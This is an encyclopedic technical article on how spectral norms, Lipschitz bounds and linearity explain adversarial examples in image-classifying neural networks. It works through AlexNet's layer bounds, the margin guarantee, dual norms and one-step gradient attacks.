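# Spectral and linear-algebra explanations of adversarial examples in neural networks

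## Adversarial examples and the linear algebra of sensitivity

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research concerns neural networks that classify images, where the change can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed several causes, including sparse training data, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and the shape of the boundary between classes. One family of explanations is based on the network's matrices. A neural network is mostly a chain of matrix multiplications, and each matrix stretches some directions more than others. A small change to the input along a strongly stretched direction can therefore cause a large change in the output.

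Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change to each that would turn the label into "ostrich". They found such a change for every picture in a randomly chosen set. The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

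Random noise of about that size has almost no effect on accuracy. In the same paper, three small networks that read handwritten digits misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised the error rate to between 2.2% and 2.6%. Changes of the same size computed specifically for each network raised it to 100%.

The contrast between adversarial and random perturbations is starker for large images. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on 20,480 images. For 94.2% of the images that the network classified correctly, they could change the label by moving the image along one computed direction. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images, drawn from a ball with a radius ten times the size of the successful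 attack. Only 2.5% of the images changed label under any of these perturbations. When the radius was one, two or five times the size of the attack, almost none did.

### Norms, layers and logits

An image with n numbers in it is a vector x, and a perturbation is a vector r that the attacker adds to it. The size of r can be measured by its ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length √(r₁² + … + rₙ²), or by its ℓ∞ norm, which is the size of the largest entry. The two can differ greatly when n is large. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, so if every entry moves by one brightness step out of 255, the ℓ∞ norm of the change is 0.004 but its ℓ2 norm is about 1.5.

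A ReLU (rectified linear unit) layer maps its input z to max(0, Wz + b), where W is a weight matrix, b is a fixed vector, and the maximum replaces every negative entry with zero. The networks considered here stack several of these layers and end with a plain matrix multiplication, which outputs the logits, one score per class. The network predicts the class with the largest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest of the other logits. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, so an attack succeeds when it pushes the margin below zero.

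### How far a network can stretch a perturbation

Every matrix W has a singular value decomposition. There is a set of perpendicular unit vectors v₁, v₂, … in the input space and another set u₁, u₂, … in the output space such that

W vᵢ = σᵢ uᵢ.

The numbers σᵢ, in decreasing order, are the singular values, and together they form the spectrum. The vectors are the singular vectors. The largest singular value, σ₁, is the spectral norm ‖W‖, so W multiplies the length of any vector by at most σ₁.

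The gain of a perturbation is the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change. A perturbation along v₁ has gain σ₁. A random perturbation is spread over all the singular vectors, so its squared gain averages (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/n for a matrix with n inputs. A matrix with a few large singular values and thousands of small ones therefore amplifies a chosen perturbation strongly but random noise very little.

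Power iteration finds σ₁ and v₁ without computing the other singular values and vectors. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Each round multiplies the component along vᵢ by σᵢ², so the component along v₁ soon becomes much larger than the others. The estimate of σ₁ approaches the true value from below, so it can't be used as a guaranteed upper bound.

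A whole ReLU network is not one matrix, but close to any given input it behaves like one. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, write this out as follows. At an input x, each hidden unit is either on (it passes its value along) or off (it outputs zero). Record the pattern of layer k as a diagonal matrix Dₖ(x) of ones and zeros. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, is then the product

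J(x) = W_L D_{L−1}(x) W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁(x) W₁.

As long as a perturbation r switches no unit on or off, the logits change by exactly J(x)r; otherwise, J(x)r is an approximation. The spectral norm of J(x), its largest singular value, is the largest gain that a very small perturbation can have at x. This also applies to networks with convolutional layers, since a convolution is multiplication by a matrix with repeated entries.

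The Lipschitz constant extends this from one point to all of them. It is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs, where f(x) is the vector of logits. A local Lipschitz constant asks the same only of inputs within some neighbourhood. For a ReLU network on the whole input space, the global constant is the largest spectral norm that J(x) reaches anywhere, including regions where no real image lies.

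Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, but finding an upper bound takes little compute. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that the Lipschitz constant of a composition of functions is at most the product of their constants. A ReLU has constant 1 and a matrix's constant is its spectral norm, so L is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is called the product bound. Szegedy and colleagues used it in the first spectral explanation of adversarial examples, after finding a bound above 1 for every layer of AlexNet.

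### The margin guarantee

A bound on the Lipschitz constant turns a margin into a safe distance. Suppose the logits have Lipschitz constant at most L in ℓ2 norm, and add a perturbation r. The vector of logits moves by some Δ whose length is at most L‖r‖. The gap between the correct class y and a rival class j shrinks by Δⱼ − Δ_y. For a fixed length of Δ, this loss is greatest when the rival's logit rises and the correct one falls by the same amount while all others stay put, and it then equals √2 ‖Δ‖. So the margin falls by at most √2 L‖r‖, and no perturbation with

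‖r‖ < margin / (√2 L)

can change the label. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the result in this form. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, build a tutorial on certified networks around the version for general norms, in which √2 becomes 2 if ℓ∞ replaces ℓ2 for both inputs and logits.

L is hard to interpret without the margin. Multiplying the last weight matrix and bias vector by ten also multiplies every logit, the margin and L by ten, but it changes no labels, and the same inputs remain adversarial examples. A large spectral norm therefore does not by itself make a network vulnerable.

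The guarantee also runs in one direction only. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out at the start that a small bound rules adversarial examples out, whereas a large one does not show that they exist. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much gets lost along the chain

margin/(bound on L) ≤ margin/(global constant) ≤ margin/(local constant) ≤ smallest adversarial perturbation,

where the constant factor is left out. In an ordinarily trained network the steps were loose by factors of about 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82. They could only estimate the true constants from the largest gradients they found, so the split is approximate, but the total is not in much doubt: the median guaranteed radius was 0.012 and the median attack that worked had length 0.97. Nearly all of the gap comes from the computed bound on the global constant, and little from the use of a global constant in place of a local one.

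### An example with two inputs

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, two classes and no hidden layer. Its logits are Wx, where W = diag(3, 0.5), so the singular values are 3 and 0.5 and the singular vectors lie along the coordinate axes. For the input x = (0.1, 0.4), the logits are (0.3, 0.2), so the classifier predicts the first class with a margin of 0.1.

The label depends only on the difference of the logits, 3x₁ − 0.5x₂. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the exact distance to the nearest change of label for a linear classifier. This distance is the gap between the predicted class's logit and a rival's, divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors, minimised over rival classes. Here it is 0.1/√9.25 ≈ 0.033, and the perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is roughly (−0.032, 0.005). An attacker confined to the second axis would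 have to move 0.2, about six times as far. The guarantee gives 0.1/(√2 × 3) ≈ 0.024, a valid lower bound that is a little under three quarters of the true distance.

The best direction lies about nine degrees from the top singular vector. The top singular vector produces the largest change in the logits taken together, while an attacker needs the largest change in one logit relative to another. The two directions nearly coincide here only because of the particular W. If W instead had rows (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), its largest singular value would be about 4.24, and the corresponding input direction would still be the first axis. But moving along that axis changes both logits equally, so it never changes the label. At the same x, the logits would be (0.5, 0.1) and the nearest flip would be 0.4 away along the second axis, while the guarantee would give only 0.067.

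Tsuzuku and colleagues give a second version of the guarantee that avoids this loss. It uses the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the last one and the length of the difference between the last layer's weight vectors. When there are no earlier layers, it gives the exact distance for both matrices.

### Attacks and adversarial training

A deep network has no such formula for the smallest change that flips its prediction, so attackers search for one. The usual method is projected gradient ascent, which Roth and colleagues set out for general norms. The attacker chooses a maximum perturbation size ε and starts from a random point within ε of the image. The attacker then repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss (the number that training minimizes) with respect to the input, takes a step that increases the loss, and returns to the nearest allowed point if the step has gone further than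 ε from the image. Under an ℓ2 limit the step follows the gradient itself, and under an ℓ∞ limit it follows the gradient's signs, so every pixel moves by the same amount. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the one-step ℓ∞ version, called the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool instead treats the network as linear around the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that linear model, and repeats from there.

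A successful attack shows that the smallest perturbation that changes the model's label is no larger than the one it found. A failed attack doesn't rule out such a perturbation, since a better search might find one. The literature therefore reports two figures. Robust accuracy, as used here, is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Certified accuracy is the share proven to be classified correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size.

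At each step of adversarial training, the trainer perturbs the training images to attack the current network, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. In principle, this minimises the worst loss within ε of each image. But Brau and colleagues note that the search finds only an approximate worst case, so the method comes with no guarantee and researchers can judge it only by attacking the trained network.

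### What an explanation has to account for

The perturbations are very small. For GoogLeNet, which also classifies photographs, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that a perturbation with about 0.2% of the image's ℓ2 norm is enough, on average, to change the label.

Random noise fails to fool a classifier partly because of geometry. If the boundary between two classes is roughly flat near an image, only the component of a perturbation perpendicular to the boundary helps to cross it. For a random unit vector in d dimensions, that component is only about 1/√d. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that random noise must therefore be about √d times as long as the best attack, where √d is 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. The √d scaling is exact for linear classifiers and carries over to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They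 also found that an attacker who can choose freely within a random subspace of only 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation about ten times the minimum length.

Sutton and colleagues show that if noise is uniform in a ball of radius δ around the image, the chance that one sample crosses a flat boundary at distance ε is at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2). This bound fits their ImageNet result fairly well but fits their results on smaller images badly. In networks that separate pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with 3,072 entries each, noise from a ball with ten times the radius of the attack flipped about 41% of the vulnerable test images at least once in 2,000 tries, while the bound allows about 0.02%. The real boundaries may be curved, or the attack, which searched along a single gradient direction, may have overestimated ε. An overestimate by a factor of two would be enough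 to explain the gap. The flat-boundary model gets the main effect right but is not precise.

Linear models are vulnerable too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, which has one weight per pixel and no hidden layers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed every pixel's value by 0.25 in the worst direction, which leaves the digits readable. Adversarial vulnerability therefore doesn't require depth or the compounding of gains over many layers.

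A perturbation made to fool one network often transfers to another that has a different architecture or was trained on different images, though it fools the second network less reliably.

Adversarial training reduces a network's errors on adversarial examples far more than training on random noise does. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of fast-gradient-sign examples, and adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%. When they instead trained the same kind of network on random noise with the same ℓ∞ limit, the error rate was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise.

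### Explanations by size and by direction

Spectral explanations of these facts come in two kinds, which papers often conflate. In explanations by size, the network amplifies perturbations too much. A layer, the product of the layers, or the Jacobian near the data has singular values that are too large relative to the margins, so a tiny perturbation grows until it changes the predicted label. If this is right, lowering the singular values while keeping the margins should make the network robust, and attacks should align closely with the top singular vectors.

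An explanation by direction holds that the classifier relies on the wrong features of the input. Its logit differences respond to directions along which the classes lie close together, or which people do not notice, so a short move in such a direction changes the label even when the gain is modest. Lowering the gain would then achieve little, because the margin would shrink with it. The classifier would need to rely on other directions, if the data contain suitable ones.

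Sutton and colleagues constructed a case in which adversarial examples arise without any amplification. Their data fill two balls of radius 1 in n dimensions, whose centres lie a short distance 2ε apart along the first axis. The classifier checks only whether the first coordinate is positive, so its score has gain 1 along that axis and 0 along all the others. In high dimensions almost all of a ball's volume lies near its equator, which puts a typical point at a distance of about ε from the boundary. The classifier is almost always right, but a perturbation slightly longer than ε can cause an error at most points. With ε = 0.05, even random perturbations of length 2.5 seldom do. The spectrum needs no repair here, because the two classes differ only slightly, along a single direction that any accurate classifier must use.

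This example also shows that both kinds of explanation are consistent with random noise failing to fool a network. Noise would fail if the spectrum had a few large singular values, and also if a flat boundary lay close to the data and the gain was 1. Transfer is more informative, because two networks can both have large spectral norms while their top singular vectors point in unrelated directions. A perturbation made for one would then have no special effect on the other. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their layer bounds were not meant to explain why adversarial examples carry over between networks and training sets. To explain transfer, an explanation based on large singular values needs the extra premise that separately trained networks amplify the same directions.

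## Worst-case bounds from the largest singular value of each layer

The 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues gave the first spectral analysis of adversarial examples, in a short section titled "Spectral Analysis of Unstability". The section uses the product bound to measure a network's sensitivity from its weights, without running an attack.

### From one layer to the whole network

Take a single ReLU layer, φ(x) = max(0, Wx + b), and compare its outputs at x and x + r. Before the ReLU acts, the two differ by exactly Wr, because the bias b cancels. The ReLU then treats each entry separately, and it can't move two numbers further apart. If both numbers are positive, their difference stays the same. If both are negative, they become zero and the difference vanishes. If one is positive and the other negative, only the positive part of the gap survives. So no entry of the difference grows, and

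‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ ‖Wr‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖r‖.

The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most its spectral norm.

AlexNet also contains max-pooling layers. Such a layer slides a small window over each feature map (the grid of outputs from one filter) and keeps the largest entry in each window. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, proved that the layer's exact constant is the square root of the largest number of windows that share an entry. They remark that the literature sometimes overlooks this. Szegedy and colleagues gave the constant as 1, arguing that the layer selects some of the entries and so can't lengthen a difference. That is correct if the windows don't overlap, but *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), which introduced AlexNet, used overlapping ones.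 With windows of 3 × 3 entries that move two steps at a time, one entry can be the largest in four windows and appear four times in the output. A change of size δ in that entry then changes the output by √(4δ²) = 2δ.

A contrast-normalisation layer divides a vector of activations by a power of its own size:

φ(x) = x / (k + ‖x‖²)^γ.

Szegedy and colleagues give k^(−γ) as an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the contrast-normalisation layer x/(k + ‖x‖²)^γ, for γ between 0.5 and 1. The layer stretches differences most near x = 0, where the denominator is smallest, so it is sensitive when k is small and shrinks differences when k is large. AlexNet normalises over neighbouring filters instead, with k = 2 and an exponent of 0.75. If the same bound holds for that version, its constant is at most about 0.59.

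The layers' constants multiply because each layer receives the difference that the previous one produced. If the first layer turns r into a difference of length at most L₁‖r‖, the second turns that into at most L₂L₁‖r‖, and after K layers

‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖ ≤ L_K ⋯ L₂ L₁ ‖r‖.

This step ignores the direction of the difference and assumes the worst case at every layer.

Luo and colleagues give the further rules that newer architectures need. A residual block adds its input to the output of its inner layers, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus that of the inner layers. If ten such blocks in a row have inner layers with constant 1, the product bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Dot-product self-attention, the central operation in large language models, has no finite constant over all inputs because the most it can amplify a change grows with the size of the input. It can be bounded only for inputs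 within a stated radius.

### The norm of a convolution

Standard software can directly compute the largest singular value of a fully connected layer's weight matrix. The matrix of a convolution is usually too large for this. For example, AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer turns 384 feature maps of 13 × 13 entries into 384 new ones of the same size, so its matrix is 64,896 × 64,896, although most entries are zero and the rest repeat the same kernel weights.

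Szegedy and colleagues instead used the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel, over its input. Because it applies the same weights at every position, a wave comes out with the same frequency but a different height. For one input map and one output map, the factor by which the height changes at each frequency, called the gain, is the magnitude of the kernel's Fourier transform. In one dimension, the kernel (1, −1) subtracts each entry's neighbour from it, which turns a constant signal into zero and doubles the fastest wave, +1, −1, +1, −1. The norm of this convolution is its largest gain, 2.

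With C input maps and D output maps, the heights of the waves at a frequency ξ form a vector of C numbers. The convolution multiplies this vector by a D × C matrix A(ξ), whose entries are the Fourier transforms of the individual kernels. Waves of different frequencies are perpendicular to each other and don't mix, so no combination of them has a higher gain than the best single frequency. Hence

‖W‖ = max ‖A(ξ)‖ over all frequencies ξ.

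In a layer with stride Δ, the kernel moves Δ entries at a time. Because it skips positions, Δ² different input frequencies look the same in the output and their effects add. A(ξ) therefore has CΔ² columns instead of C. AlexNet's first layer has three colour channels, 96 filters and stride 4, so its A(ξ) is a 96 × 48 matrix.

*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) proves that the same approach yields all the singular values of a stride-1 convolution, by combining those of the small matrices. AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer has 169 of these matrices, each 384 × 384. The paper's program for the calculation is two lines long. The singular values are exact only if the feature map wraps around at its edges. They are approximate for most real layers, which pad the edges with zeros. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) reduces the computation further with local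 Fourier analysis, a related technique.

Some researchers had approximated a convolutional layer's spectral norm by rearranging the kernel's weights into one small matrix and using that matrix's spectral norm. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that this value never exceeds the layer's true norm and can be smaller by a factor that depends on the layer's geometry, so it can't serve as an upper bound without a correction.

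### The figures for AlexNet

Szegedy and colleagues list the following bounds for AlexNet's eight weight layers. The last column, which is not in their paper, gives the running product.

| Layer | Stride | Upper bound | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 4 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 1 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 1 | 7 | 193 |
| Convolution 4 | 1 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 1 | 11 | 15,881 |
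| Fully connected 1 | – | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | – | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | – | 4 | 792,792 |

The product is about 790,000, with the convolutions contributing a factor of nearly 16,000 and the fully connected layers a factor of 50. It leaves out the three overlapping pooling layers, with constant 2 each, and the two normalisation layers, with constant 0.59 each. Including them would multiply the product by 8 and 0.35 respectively, giving about 2.2 million. Since even the first layer's bound exceeds 1, Szegedy and colleagues concluded that instability can begin there.

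These numbers are far larger than the attacks require. The perturbations that made AlexNet label images "ostrich" had an average distortion of 0.0065. If this is the root-mean-square change per entry, which is how the paper measures distortion in its digit experiments, the perturbation of a 224 × 224 colour image has an ℓ2 norm of about 2.5. Under the product bound, it could move the vector of logits by as much as 2 million. If the logit for "ostrich" starts 20 below the highest logit, the vector has to move by at least 20/√2 ≈ 14 to close the gap. A movement of 14 requires an average gain of less than 6.

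If we ignore pooling and normalisation, the product bound guarantees that no perturbation shorter than margin/(√2 × 790,000) can change AlexNet's label. For a margin of 20, this distance is about 0.00002, which is too small to be useful in practice. The table is consistent with the successful attacks but doesn't predict them, because a large upper bound doesn't show that adversarial examples exist. A product bound of 100 would also have been consistent with the attacks, since it would guarantee a distance of only 0.14 at the same margin.

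Szegedy and colleagues also suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, an idea that later researchers tested.

### Why the size of the bound means little without the margin

Whether 790,000 is large depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying AlexNet's last weight matrix and bias vector by ten would raise the last entry in the table from 4 to 40 and the product to 7.9 million, but the margins would also grow tenfold and no image would change its label. Dividing the same weights and biases by 792,792 would reduce the product bound to 1, but a margin of 20 would shrink to 0.000025 and the network would be just as easy to fool.

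The bounds for individual layers are even harder to interpret. A ReLU passes positive factors through unchanged, since max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for any c > 0. Multiplying the weights and biases of the first fully connected layer by 10 and dividing the weights of the second by 10 therefore leaves the network's function unchanged, but changes the two bounds from 3.12 and 4 to 31.2 and 0.4. A bound above 1 is thus no sign of a fault in that particular layer. AlexNet's first two convolutions can be rescaled in the same way if the constants of the normalisation layer between them change as well. This weakens the remark that instability can begin in the first layer, because rescaling could lower that layer's bound of 2.75 and raise the second layer's bound instead.

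Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, obtained a product of 36.2 million for AlexNet, about 46 times as high. They attribute the difference to using different trained weights. Without the margins, we can't tell from these two numbers which version is easier to fool.

### Singular vectors that do not line up

The product bound is exact only if the difference leaving each layer points along the direction that the next layer stretches most. Nothing in the definition of a network ensures this. Let

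W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10).

Suppose W₁ stretches the first axis by a factor of 10 and shrinks the second by the same factor, while W₂ does the reverse. Both matrices have spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100. But W₂W₁ is the identity matrix, so every perturbation has a gain of exactly 1. With a ReLU between the two layers, the Lipschitz constant is still 1.

If W₂ is instead diag(10, 0.1), both layers have the same singular values as before, but a perturbation along the first axis now has a gain of 100 and the product bound is exact. No formula that uses only the layers' singular values can distinguish these two networks. Even an explanation by size must therefore account for how each layer's singular vectors are oriented relative to those of the next.

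Scaman and Virmaux estimated how much misalignment might matter in an idealised case where each layer has one dominant singular value and the top singular vectors of different layers are random. Let u be the direction of one layer's strongest output and v the input direction that the next layer stretches most. Their overlap is the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ. In n dimensions the positive and negative products nearly cancel, leaving an overlap of about 1/√n. A ReLU can switch off the units whose products are negative, which for large n raises the overlap to at most about 1/π. Each ReLU layer between two matrices therefore reduces the product bound by a factor of at least π. Five matrices have four such layers between them, so the bound falls by a factor of at least π⁴, or about 97.

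The same rule would reduce the bound of 790,000 to about 260 if applied to the seven gaps between AlexNet's weight layers. This only indicates the scale of the effect, since trained layers have neither random singular vectors nor a single dominant singular value. If the second singular value is a tenth of the first, the general formula limits the factor per gap to 0.54 instead of 0.32. If it is half the first, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement, because a difference with no component along the top singular direction can still be stretched along the second.

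### Hidden units that are switched off

The product bound also treats every hidden unit as if it were on. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, illustrate the cost with the absolute value function, which a network with two hidden units can compute as

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

The slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value. The first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and the second is the row (1, 1). Each has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2. This bound includes both units, although at most one is on at any x.

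Different weights would not help, at least in the ℓ∞ norm. Huster and colleagues proved a lower limit that depends on the sizes of all the changes in a function's slope along a line, plus the steepness of the slope at each end. The product bound of any ReLU network that computes the function is at least half this total. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has steepness 1 at both ends, so the bound is at least 2. A zigzag with n corners and slopes of 1 and −1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its product bound is at least n + 1, so the gap grows with the number of corners even though the function never gets steeper.

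### Tighter bounds

One remedy is to take the largest spectral norm of W_L D_{L−1} ⋯ D₁ W₁ over all patterns of active and inactive units. Pintore and Després (2024) point out in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that the number of patterns doubles with every additional hidden unit, which makes a complete search impossible for most networks. Even this maximum can exceed the true Lipschitz constant, because some patterns never occur. For example, the function max(0, x) − max(0, −x − 1) has slope 0 or 1 everywhere, and its two hidden units are never active together, but a search over all patterns would include the one with both active and return 2. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two weight layers, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

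Methods that need less computation can partly tighten the product bound. Pintore and Després call the product bound the "worst bound" and review an alternative by Combettes and Pesquet, which multiplies some neighbouring weight matrices together before taking norms and averages over all the ways of grouping them. In the example with W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10), it averages ‖W₂W₁‖ = 1 and ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ = 100 to get 50.5. Scaman and Virmaux instead search over the on-off patterns between each pair of neighbouring layers separately, which gives the exact answer of 1 here. For AlexNet, though, their approximate version still gives an estimate of over 5 million.

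Avant and Morgansen restrict the bound to perturbations of limited size around a given image. They compute the highest value each unit's input can reach within that distance. A unit whose highest value is zero or less stays off throughout, so they delete its row from the layer's matrix and the matching column from the next one, then take the spectral norm of what remains. But they must multiply the allowed distance by each layer's bound in turn, so an overestimate in an early layer makes it harder to prove that later units stay off. As the perturbation limit grows, their result approaches the ordinary product bound.

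## The linear argument: many tiny changes that add up

The product bound concerns a whole chain of matrices, but in 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a single row of weights is enough to produce adversarial examples if the row is long.

Take a classifier with two classes that computes one score, w·x + b, and chooses the class by the sign of the score. Suppose an attacker may change each of the n inputs by at most ε. The best attack moves every input by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where its weight is negative. This perturbation, ε·sign(w), changes the score by

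ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn,

where m is the average absolute weight and ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. The perturbation's ℓ∞ norm is ε however many inputs there are, but if m stays the same, its effect grows in proportion to n.

### Dual norms

The ℓ1 norm of the weights appears in this formula because the attacker's limit is an ℓ∞ norm. For a limit in any norm, the largest change in the score per unit of perturbation is the dual norm of w:

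‖w‖* = max w·r over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ 1.

The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, because the best perturbation of a given Euclidean length points along w. Under an ℓ1 limit, the best perturbation changes only the input whose weight is largest in absolute value, so the dual is the ℓ∞ norm. In each case, the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary has size |w·x + b| / ‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of w.

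Dual norms also connect the argument to the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest possible gain when its input and output are both measured in the ℓ2 norm. If both are measured in the ℓ∞ norm instead, the largest possible gain is the largest row sum of absolute entries. For a matrix with the single row w, the spectral norm is ‖w‖₂ and the ℓ∞ gain is ‖w‖₁.

These two numbers can be far apart. Let n = 150,528, the number of values in a 224 × 224 colour image, and draw the weights from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. Then ‖w‖₂ is about 1. The average absolute weight is √(2/(πn)) ≈ 0.0021, so ‖w‖₁ is about 310. The aligned perturbation changes the score by about 310ε, while adding or subtracting ε at random typically changes it by about ε. If ε is one brightness step out of 255, these changes are about 1.2 and 0.004. If b = 0, an image with a root-mean-square pixel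 value of 0.5 typically has a score of about 0.5 in absolute value, so an aligned perturbation of one brightness step per pixel value is usually enough to change the score's sign.

Nothing in this example amplifies a perturbation in ℓ2 norm. The aligned perturbation has length ε√n ≈ 388ε and changes the score by 310ε, so its gain is 0.8. The random perturbation is just as long, but its gain is about 1/388. The aligned attack succeeds because it points in the right direction and the ℓ∞ limit allows it to be long in ℓ2 norm. A spectral norm of 1 therefore offers little protection against ℓ∞ attacks on large images.

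### What one-step attacks show about linearity

The fast gradient sign method applies the same reasoning to a deep network, with the gradient of the loss in place of w. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this to work because designers choose nearly linear components, which are easier to train. Their examples included ReLUs and maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions.

The attack that raised the error of logistic regression to 99% used ε = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1. At the same ε, a softmax classifier for all ten digits (logistic regression for more than two classes) misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed images, and a maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional maxout network for CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1, on images scaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

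For contrast, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports results for a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored centre. It misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images.

These results made it hard to argue that adversarial examples need extreme nonlinearity. They are weaker evidence about tiny perturbations, since a change of 0.25 in every pixel is easy to see. Szegedy and colleagues had already fooled digit networks completely with changes about a quarter as large.

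A successful one-step attack shows that the gradient at the image points towards a wrong label and that the network outputs this label at distance ε, but it doesn't show that the logits change linearly along the way. A direct test would compare the change in the logits that the gradient predicts with the actual change. Goodfellow and colleagues came closest to this when they plotted the ten logits of a maxout network while moving one image of a 4 along the attack direction. The logits followed visibly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. Maxout networks are piecewise linear by construction, so the informative part is the length of the segments. The plot also covers only one image and one direction.

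Researchers still sometimes treat vulnerability to one-step attacks as a measure of linearity. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses this measure in a study of training images altered to make them useless for learning. But a network's accuracy under a one-step attack also falls if its gradients get steeper while its margins stay the same, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that the network has become more linear.

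One objection to the linear argument is that attacks with many small steps work better than attacks with one step. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) takes this as a sign that local nonlinearity matters. If a two-class score were exactly linear, extra steps could not help. With more classes, they can help a little even when the logits are linear, because the loss gradient averages over the rival classes while the attacker needs to reach only one of them. This effect seems too small to explain why networks trained on one-step attacks can resist those attacks but fail against multi-step ones.

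The linear approximation works better for very small perturbations. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, note that an attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of gradient penalty and adversarial training, then attacked them iteratively with perturbations limited to 0.5% of the pixel range. A network's average gradient norm almost determined its vulnerability, regardless of the training method.

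*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports a similar result at larger scale. Penalising the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on unaltered ImageNet photographs gave a Swin Transformer 92% of the robust accuracy of the best adversarial training. Gradients clearly account for much of the vulnerability, but a penalty may also make a network smoother, so its success is weaker evidence about ordinary networks.

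### Does a larger image make a classifier more vulnerable?

The formula εmn grows in proportion to n only if the average weight magnitude m stays fixed, and in practice it doesn't. Designers usually set the variance of a unit's initial weights inversely proportional to its number of inputs, n, to keep signals at a steady size from layer to layer. The average weight magnitude then shrinks like 1/√n, so the effect of the attack grows like √n.

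Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of ReLU networks at initialisation, the ℓ2 norm of a logit's gradient is about 1 for any image size and architecture in the class, while its ℓ1 norm grows like √n, where n is the number of pixels. The derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the logit, and each active path contributes the product of its weights. Every weight has variance 2/(number of inputs to its unit), and the proof assumes that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs regardless of the weights. The number of paths then cancels against the variances, which leaves an expected squared derivative of 1/n per pixel. As in the Gaussian example, the same change per pixel makes a longer perturbation in a larger image, but the logit is no more sensitive per unit of ℓ2 length.

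Tanay and Griffin (2016) object in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the natural signal also grows with the input dimension n. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, w·x and the change caused by the attack both grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays constant.

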